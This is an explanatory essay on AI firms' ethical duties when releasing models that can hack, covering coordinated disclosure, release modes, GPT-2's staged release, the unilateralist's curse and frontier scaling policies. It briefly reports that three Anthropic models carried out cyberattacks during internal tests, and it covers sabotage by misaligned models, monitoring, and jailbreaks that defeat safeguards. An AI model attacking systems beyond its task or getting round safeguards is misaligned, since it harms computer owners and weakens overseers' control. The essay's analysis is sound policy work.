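# The ethical responsibility of AI firms for releasing models that can hack

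## Dual-use hacking ability, ways of releasing a model, and grounds for a duty

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build general-purpose AI models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and they can now hack, meaning they can find flaws in other people's programs and write code that exploits them. This skill is dual-use because it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Security staff use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. A firm that has trained such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. Much of the risk falls on people who have no part in that decision and may never use the model, such as the patients of a hospital whose records system contains one of the flaws. What the firm owes those people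 is an ethical question as well as a legal one, and the answer depends partly on how software is repaired and how firms give people access to their models.

AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked it since 2023. The institute's tests began with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text), and now include simulated multi-stage attacks, The Decoder reported in April 2026. By late 2026 the strongest models were finding serious flaws in browsers that specialists had examined for years, and writing attacks in large numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and developed attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI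 Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the name's length. If someone enters 500 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and usually the program just crashes. Someone can find this flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check, or by feeding the program odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs a separate skill, which is writing an exploit, the code or procedure that turns the flaw into an attack. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, gives the example of finding inputs that corrupt memory so precisely that the attacker can run any code they like.

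According to CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies whose products contain them, a finder can stay quiet, tell the maker, tell a coordinator, or publish. Attackers stay quiet, and as long as the maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and no repair for it exists.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how coordinated disclosure works when both sides cooperate. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, who checks the report, acknowledges it and says when a patch will be ready. The finder agrees to publish on the day the patch is released and may test it beforehand. Both sides draft public notices and show them to each other. Some large customers may get the patch early. When the maker releases the patch, both sides publish, and the flaw is entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In practice, makers sometimes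 fail to answer, dispute that the flaw is serious, or turn out to be one of several companies that used the same faulty code. Some finders then lose patience and publish anyway. CERT/CC accepts this, but recommends sending the maker a draft first.

A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Its release also gives attackers a hint about the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* therefore warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour the attacker when the people running the software cannot act on it.

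Suppose a model reports that a certain line of code fails to check the length of a name, and supplies an input that proves it. The same report gives the software's maintainer a bug to fix and a test to confirm the repair, and gives a criminal the start of an attack. Whether it helps or harms depends on who asked and what they do next, and the model has little information about either. The two sides also don't gain equally. An attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine, while a defender has to get through the whole process of repairing the flaw and installing the update, including the slow steps that people carry out. A model that finds flaws a hundred times faster does not make a hospital install updates any faster. It therefore matters a good deal who gets the model first and how long their head start lasts.

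### Ways of releasing a model

Firms have more choices than making a model "open" or "closed". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls this a false dichotomy, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. Those levels are mostly based on how users get access to the model. For hacking, who uses the model matters more than how they access it, so it makes sense to order the forms of release by how many people they reach.

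Under internal use, only the firm's staff and the programs they run have access to the model. The firm can log every request and stop any use it objects to. Outsiders still face some risk, since thieves may copy the model's files and a model under test may reach computers it should not. Outsiders also know least about the model at this stage, and they depend on the firm to publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

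The firm may then give a few partners access under contract, typically makers of widely used software. It knows who they are and can end any partner's access. The contract determines how much of their work the firm sees, and partners looking for flaws in their own code have good reason to keep the results private.

Trusted access opens a less restricted version of the model to any user who passes a check of identity and purpose. The firm can monitor these users and ban those who misuse the model. The check establishes who a user is, but it is much weaker evidence that they own the server they target.

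Under general access, anyone with an account can use the model, and the firm relies on safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse some requests, monitors accounts, and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. An attacker's request can be identical to a defender's, so a classifier strict enough to block the attacker will also block the defender. Users also find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. The firm can then repair the safeguard or withdraw the model from all users.

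When a firm releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's files so that anyone can run and alter the model. The firm cannot recall the model or see what users do with it. The only remaining restrictions are the licence terms, which a criminal can ignore.

Instead of releasing a model's weights openly, a developer can keep the model behind its own interface, which is called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane and says that the interface lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Revoking access prevents further requests but does not take back exploits the model has already written. Tight control also has a drawback, which Solaiman describes as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. When fewer people have a model that is good at finding flaws, everyone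 else depends on them more.

### Blame, duty and the law

People arguing about AI releases often use "responsible" in two senses without distinguishing them. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams (2018) separates responsibility for having done something from responsibility to do something, which philosophers call retrospective and prospective responsibility. Suppose a criminal uses a released model to shut down a hospital. Retrospective responsibility concerns whether the firm deserves blame, while prospective responsibility concerns who must now help the hospital and what the firm must do before its next release. A firm that took every sensible precaution may deserve no blame and still owe help, because nobody else understands its model as well. But nobody deserves blame for failing to do what they had no duty to do, so anyone who condemns a release has to say what the firm owed the public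 when it decided to release the model.

Moral and legal responsibility also diverge. A firm can wrong the public without breaking any law, and it can lose a lawsuit without having done anything shameful. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (2007), the political philosopher David Miller gives the example of "Bad Samaritan" laws, which in some countries oblige a passer-by to rescue someone in danger of death or serious injury when the rescuer runs no significant risk. Calling the police is often enough. Elsewhere a passer-by can legally watch a stranger drown, though almost everyone would think it monstrous. The law can also hold a firm liable when it has done nothing morally wrong, because courts in many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness.

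*Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017) uses a case from the political theorist Anna Stilz to argue that a company itself can have duties, not only the people in it. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight struck Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. An inquiry found that the main cause was poor company organisation, which had led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees contributed, but none of them could reasonably have foreseen the disaster. If only individuals can be responsible, most of the responsibility for those deaths belongs to no one, which is hard to accept. The same reasoning applies to a model release, which also involves many people.

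### Six grounds for a duty

The clearest reason for a firm to owe the public something is that it caused harm. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, accepts the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever does the damage bears the cost of repair. The principle deters polluters and, more fundamentally, treats people as agents responsible for their effects on the world. With hacking, however, the damage occurs only if someone else freely chooses to misuse the model. The firm's share of responsibility also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If the attacker could have done the same with last year's free model, the release made little difference.

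Foresight strengthens the case for a duty. In a passage that Dzah quotes, Miller holds people responsible for consequences "that a reasonable person would have foreseen", intended or not. Under this standard, a firm can't escape responsibility by never testing its models for hacking ability, as it could if only actual foresight counted. But foresight alone is not enough to create a duty, since a shopkeeper who sells better goods can foresee a rival's losses and owes the rival nothing.

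A firm's control over the means of attack varies most with how it releases the model. A firm that runs the model on its own computers handles every request and can refuse an attacker's, but a firm that has published the weights can't refuse requests to copies that others run. Still, it would be odd if a firm could escape a duty by giving up the means of meeting it, since it had full control when it chose to publish the weights.

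Profiting from a risky activity is a reason to help pay for its costs, but profit is a poor guide to who should act. The software maker also earned money from the flawed product, and so did the company that rented out the computers.

Someone with a rare ability to help should be the one to act, whether or not they are to blame. Miller imagines several people on a river bank and someone drowning. If they all jump in they will get in each other's way, so the strongest swimmer should go. A firm whose model finds flaws that nobody else can find is in a similar position. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), however, Miller pointed out that capacity combines how effectively someone can help with how much of a burden helping would be, because the strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, replies that the burden has nothing to do with capacity.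 Someone in work clothes can save a child just as well as someone in a swimsuit, and has just as strong an obligation. That seems right when only clothes are at stake, but an AI firm would point to much larger costs, starting with computing power it could otherwise sell. Costs that large have to affect what the firm is obliged to do, whether or not they are part of its capacity. Williams worries instead that the capacity principle is unfair, because it can burden someone who saved their resources and pass over a spendthrift who helped cause the trouble.

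Finally, a firm may have a duty because it made a promise. On Dzah's reading of Miller, breaking a promise is one way an agent can be morally at fault. AI firms have published scaling policies, which set out the precautions that particular model abilities require. To the extent that these policies are commitments, the public can hold the firms to them. This ground for a duty needs the least philosophical argument, but it applies only to firms that have published such commitments.

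### When the grounds disagree

Miller's 2001 article is about remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right that does not fall equally on everyone. Without some way of assigning it, people wait for each other. Miller's 2007 paper cites studies of people who collapse in the street, which found that the more bystanders there are, the less likely anyone is to help. A policeman can solve the problem by handing out tasks. A shared norm that singles out one person can also solve it, but the plausible norms "do not, unfortunately, all point in the same direction". According to Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller's solution is to look at every connection between the possible helpers and those in need, including causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity and benefit. No connection automatically outweighs another. "There is no algorithm",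 so people have to fall back on intuition.

Miller was writing about nations, but the same difficulty arises here, because each party can argue with some justification that another is responsible. Suppose a criminal uses a released model to find a zero-day in a hospital's records software. The criminal is to blame, but is probably abroad and won't repair anything. The software maker introduced the flaw and is best placed to write the patch, which the hospital has to install. The AI firm could foresee that somebody would try this, and if it hosts the model, it can close the account and give its logs to the police. A government can compel the others to act.

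Williams tries to improve on intuition by ranking the people who might have a duty to act. In one example, the people outside a burning building include a fireman, some able-bodied strangers, and a woman in a wheelchair who started the fire. The fireman's role, the strangers' strength, and the woman's guilt are each possible grounds for a duty to help, though the woman cannot go in. A ranking settles who must act when the person above them fails to. This is useful if, for example, a software maker ignores a report of a flaw and the AI firm that found it has to decide what to do with it.

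Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory can let those who caused a harm escape the duty to remedy it. This objection applies to AI firms, since somebody else is nearly always better placed to write the patch. The sensible response is to have the software's maker write the patch, because it can, and have those who wrongly contributed to the attack pay part of the cost afterwards. That does not help with what Miller calls a "protection gap", where the victims can rightly demand protection and everyone able to provide it can rightly refuse because it costs too much. Old software whose maker has gone out of business may well fall into that gap.

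### The toolmaker's answer

A much narrower view of a firm's duty is that the maker of a general-purpose tool need only describe it honestly and obey the law, and that what customers do with it is a matter for them and the police. Virus writers use compilers, the programs that turn written code into something a computer can run, but people don't blame compiler makers for viruses.

This view deserves serious consideration. The attacker does choose to attack. The hacking skill is also hard to separate from the rest of the product. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Anthropic's model as a general-purpose one that is also "strikingly capable" at security tasks. And a company that decides who counts as a trustworthy defender has power that no electorate gave it. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes that last point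 in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, but he does not conclude that toolmakers should be left alone, because he thinks society needs independent audits and mandatory disclosure.

Williams argues that companies have more than one set of duties, in response to the related view that they exist to make profits and so have no business pursuing justice. Obeying just laws may be enough while the state does its part, but a company has to do more when the state cannot or will not. States often fail to do their part with AI because new models arrive within months and legislation takes years. To describe a hacking model honestly, a firm also has to measure how well it hacks and admit how often its safeguards fail.

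The comparison with a compiler fails when a firm offers a model over the internet, because the firm carries out each request on its own machines, whereas a compiler's maker has no control over how customers use it. The firm is more like a locksmith whom a stranger asks to open a door than a shop that sells lock picks, and a locksmith ought to ask whose house it is. A firm that releases open weights is more like the shop. But defending the toolmaker view then also requires showing that the firm was entitled to give up control, which doesn't follow from its being honest and obeying the law.

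## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, and people began to argue publicly about whether a firm is entitled to give up control of a model. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

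OpenAI was mostly worried about deception. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of 14 February, listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, and mass-produced spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or similar information). OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it could hope only to gain time.

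### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised further discussion in six months but set no date for releasing the full model. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions so that people could study each one before the next came out. The table gives each version's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the credibility scores that people gave its text in a Cornell University survey, as OpenAI reported them in November.

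| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. The Middlebury Institute trained the model further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. In a Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use. A platform that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 of every million.

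*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's follow-up report (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. OpenAI's team monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. The people discussing it did not seem to understand the technology well, and the team thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. State hackers rarely plan on public forums, so this monitoring revealed little about the most capable tier.

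The best argument for releasing the full model was that doing so added little risk. Readers found its text barely more credible than the August version's, and other people were building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule. Its stated reason was to give the field a complete test case of staged release, which may have been useful but is different from protecting the public.

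### Publicity and open science

Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. One of them, Matt Gardner, complained in The Next Web that journalists had seen the results early under an embargo, while no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had said a few days earlier that the aim was partly to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

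A firm can sincerely fear its own model and also enjoy the attention, so the accusation that OpenAI wanted publicity doesn't show that its warning was false. Gardner's complaint about evidence is more serious. OpenAI asked the public to believe that the model was dangerous when the people best able to check had no access to it, and its outside partnerships came only later.

Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, objected that researchers make faster progress when they can build on each other's code, and that they can't verify a striking result without it. Zhang also argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against deceptive technologies, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop did little damage because everyone learned that photographs can be faked, and Zhang expected the same of machine-written text. Zhang agreed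 that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. Zhang would also allow a short delay in risky cases if the developer committed to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that the value of access to AI depends on what people use it for.

Zhang's argument is fairly persuasive for fake news, but it does not extend to hacking. A hospital that knows attackers have a powerful model is no safer until it patches its software. Anyone who supports openly releasing a hacking model needs a different argument, presumably that defenders will use the model to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

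### The dual-use dilemma

Biologists had argued about publishing dangerous results long before GPT-2. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) discusses a well-known case in which Australian scientists tried to control periodic mouse infestations with a virus that would make mice infertile. They added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They published the result in 2001. The same change might allow smallpox to defeat the human vaccine, and the technique was in ordinary textbooks. However, an attacker would still need smallpox, which officially exists in only two laboratories.

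The scientists meant no harm. They faced a dilemma because of what other people, whom Miller and Selgelid call secondary users, might do with their work. Publication could help both people who design vaccines and people who want to make weapons. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, adds that a dilemma exists only if the risk of misuse is high enough to make it unclear whether the researcher may go ahead. Without a condition like this, the dilemma would arise throughout science, because much knowledge has some harmful use. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted the mousepox result. But once the scientists had it, they could foresee the misuse and could still choose whether to publish.

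An AI firm is in the same position after it has trained and tested a model. Even if its own intentions are good, it can foresee that some users will have bad ones. But the case for publishing is weaker for a firm than for a university. Miller and Selgelid base much of that case on a human right to free inquiry, which they think universities exist to protect, and even there they allow the right to life to override it. A company selling a product can't invoke that right to the same extent. Miller and Selgelid also worry that companies put profit first and aren't subject to the ethics committees that oversee university research. Companies often keep their discoveries secret, which keeps dangerous results out of print but prevents the public from judging how dangerous they are.

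A model also leaves an attacker less to do than a scientific paper does. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how the focus of security policy shifted from controlling technologies, for instance through export controls, to the research itself. With AI models, the problem is again partly the technology. Someone who reads the mousepox paper still needs a laboratory, a virus and training, but a downloaded model is a tool that does some of the attacker's work. Miller and Selgelid distinguish findings that people can apply directly to cause harm from those that need much more research first. A model that writes working exploits is close to the first kind. GPT-2 was not, since Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from it without human supervision.

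The mousepox researcher Ian Ramshaw also made the marginal-risk argument when he said it was too late for censorship because enough dangerous biology was already in print for anyone determined to use it. Miller and Selgelid answer that a book that gathers scattered findings and explains how to use them as weapons differs from the findings themselves. Their answer applies even more strongly to a capable model, which can gather and explain the findings on request.

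Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for a third option between publishing and silence, an approach they call "designing-in ethics". A journal might print a result without the details needed to repeat it and give those details only to people with security clearance. For something as bad as a new smallpox, they would delay publication until a vaccine was widely available and confidentially inform scientists who could develop one. Software makers and the people who find flaws in their products do much the same when they agree to publish only once a patch is ready. AI firms have an advantage over biologists because they can also let people use a model without giving them its files. OpenAI chose to publish weights at every stage of GPT-2's release, so it controlled when people got them but not what happened afterwards. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI lost control even of the timing in 2022,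 when the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after a staged release began.

### The unilateralist's curse

Miller and Selgelid find it hard to say who should make these decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason not to leave them to each developer separately. Suppose five developers have built similar models, and releasing one would do more harm than good. Each developer judges honestly and independently, with a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 67%, compared with 20% if there were only one developer.

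If each of *N* developers independently has a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a harmful release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers in the example, it rises to 89%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction.

Suppose the five agree to vote and abide by the result. A harmful release then requires at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of that is only about 6%.

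Both figures hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Real firms read the same research and feel the same commercial pressure, so they will often be wrong together. That makes it less likely that one firm will release a model when the others hold back, but it also makes a vote a weaker safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is acting for the common good, but firms earn money from releases, which probably makes them more likely to see a release as safe.

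Two attempts to copy GPT-2 fit the model fairly well. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision could not prevent a group at Brown University from publishing a similar language model, which they did partly to show that it could be done.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for developers to talk to one another. A developer who can't consult the others can still ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour of release, and become more cautious as a result. Solaiman and colleagues recommended better communication between labs, since OpenAI had announced GPT-2 without knowing whether or when others would publish something similar. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) went further and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who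 gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding.

A vote among only the developers able to release a model is biased towards release, because it excludes developers who thought the project unwise and never built one. It also excludes the people a release would affect, which in the case of hacking means nearly everyone who depends on a computer.

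The curse can also block releases that would do good. If any one of the five developers can veto such a release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly fearing it, it will be blocked 67% of the time. If the model finds software flaws, a veto would leave defenders without a tool they need. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, and that a vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

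Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, sensibly argues that the curse matters most where society has no later checks to catch problems, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problems. Armstrong singles out large technology companies, which can put a product in front of many people at once. The release of a frontier model fits that description well enough to justify a shared decision, though preferably one that no single participant can veto.

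### When the feared harm does not appear

OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It published the full model the same day, so this finding covered only the smaller versions. But even a complete absence of harm would not show that the caution was unreasonable. A release with a one-in-ten chance of causing serious damage will probably cause none, yet delaying it can still be justified. The downside here was a nine-month wait for a model that several groups could build for themselves. The lack of harm also does not show that the delay worked, because the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

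*From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent. It set a mixed precedent. The phrase "too dangerous to release" became attached to GPT-2, although it does not appear in OpenAI's rather hesitant announcement, and when the harms a warning describes do not seem to happen, the next warning is easier to dismiss. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the developer Simon Willison remarked that such claims are "a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution to be justified this time.

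A firm that wants people to believe its warnings has to offer evidence that outsiders can check. In 2019 OpenAI had mainly hand-picked samples and a forecast of how people might misuse GPT-2. Evidence of hacking ability is easier to provide, because a software maker can confirm that a reported flaw is real.

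## What the firms' scaling policies promise about hacking ability

OpenAI improvised its plan for releasing GPT-2. In 2023 AI firms began to plan their precautions in advance, in published scaling policies. Outsiders can compare such a policy with what the firm later does, and the firm has to think about precautions before it has a finished product to sell. But a policy helps only with the abilities it covers. Anthropic published the first scaling policy, which has never included a capability threshold for hacking, meaning a level of hacking ability that would call for stronger precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set one.

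### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It built the policy on what it later called conditional, or if-then, commitments (Anthropic, 2026). For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the firm had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would need.

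Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If those measures weren't ready in time, Anthropic was supposed to stop. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how an exception to this commitment grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

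The policy did change what the firm built. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other firms to act, but ambiguous results like these persuaded hardly anyone.

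Hacking was not part of this system. Williams and Freund note that the older versions mentioned cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment". Anthropic would keep studying the ability, but no result would automatically require it to act.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so one firm's precautions may achieve little if the others don't take them. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. For instance, protecting a model's weights from theft by a hostile state became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but dropped the language that implied it would pause.

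Anthropic replaced that language with a promise to publish more information. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that only its staff use. In each report, it must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what the firm does next. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too. Anthropic must then describe how its precautions compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

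Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks in-house at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

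Some commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it has. If just one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

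An unusually good hacking model almost certainly would not trigger the promised delays, although the promises sound as though they would apply to one. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model could be the best hacker in the world without meeting that definition.

### Four thresholds, none for hacking

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

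| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **New chemical or biological weapons:** a model can stand in for the few experts able to develop them | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded teams |
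| **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** a model has enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor AI development, research stronger security, test models' behaviour, and get outside review | Show that state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

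No row covers a model that helps its users hack. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its web page for the policy on 2 December 2026.

The third and fourth rows cover hacking indirectly. The third is relevant to models that break into computers on their own initiative. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The fourth row's recommendation covers catastrophic harm of any kind, which could include a cyberattack, but it applies only once AI can automate research.

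Version 3.0 removed even the old mention of cyber operations, and Anthropic did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the policy's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harms such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Using a model to shut down a hospital for a week would do terrible damage, but it would fall far short of that definition.

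A policy for the worst risks can reasonably leave out ordinary cybercrime, but it is harder to justify leaving out a model that can attack the operating systems and browsers nearly everyone uses. Anthropic sets a lower bar in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Catastrophic risks there include a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

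### The footnote about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the RSP covers remained low, and nothing in the policy would have stopped it from selling the model to the public.

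Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since it gave up sales that its policy allowed. But the public could not have known in advance that it would, and could not have accused it of breaking the policy if it had made those sales. A threshold for hacking would also have required the firm to think about what would make a general release acceptable before it had a model ready to release.

The system card contains the beginnings of a standard. Anthropic sorts risky requests into three groups: those that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; those that sometimes do, such as developing an exploit; and those that often do, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For future models with strong hacking skills that it releases to the general public, it plans to block the first group, and the second "in many or most cases". This is more useful to a hospital worried about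 being hacked than anything in the RSP, but it is only a plan, and Anthropic would decide the exceptions.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

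When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and, before releasing it, have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, since a model that capable could do damage before any customer uses it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

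The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", including one for hacking. A model reaches that level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The firm runs early-warning tests intended to catch a model before it gets there. Once a model reaches the level, the firm must write a safety case, a structured argument that its precautions have made the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before a general release. The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights.

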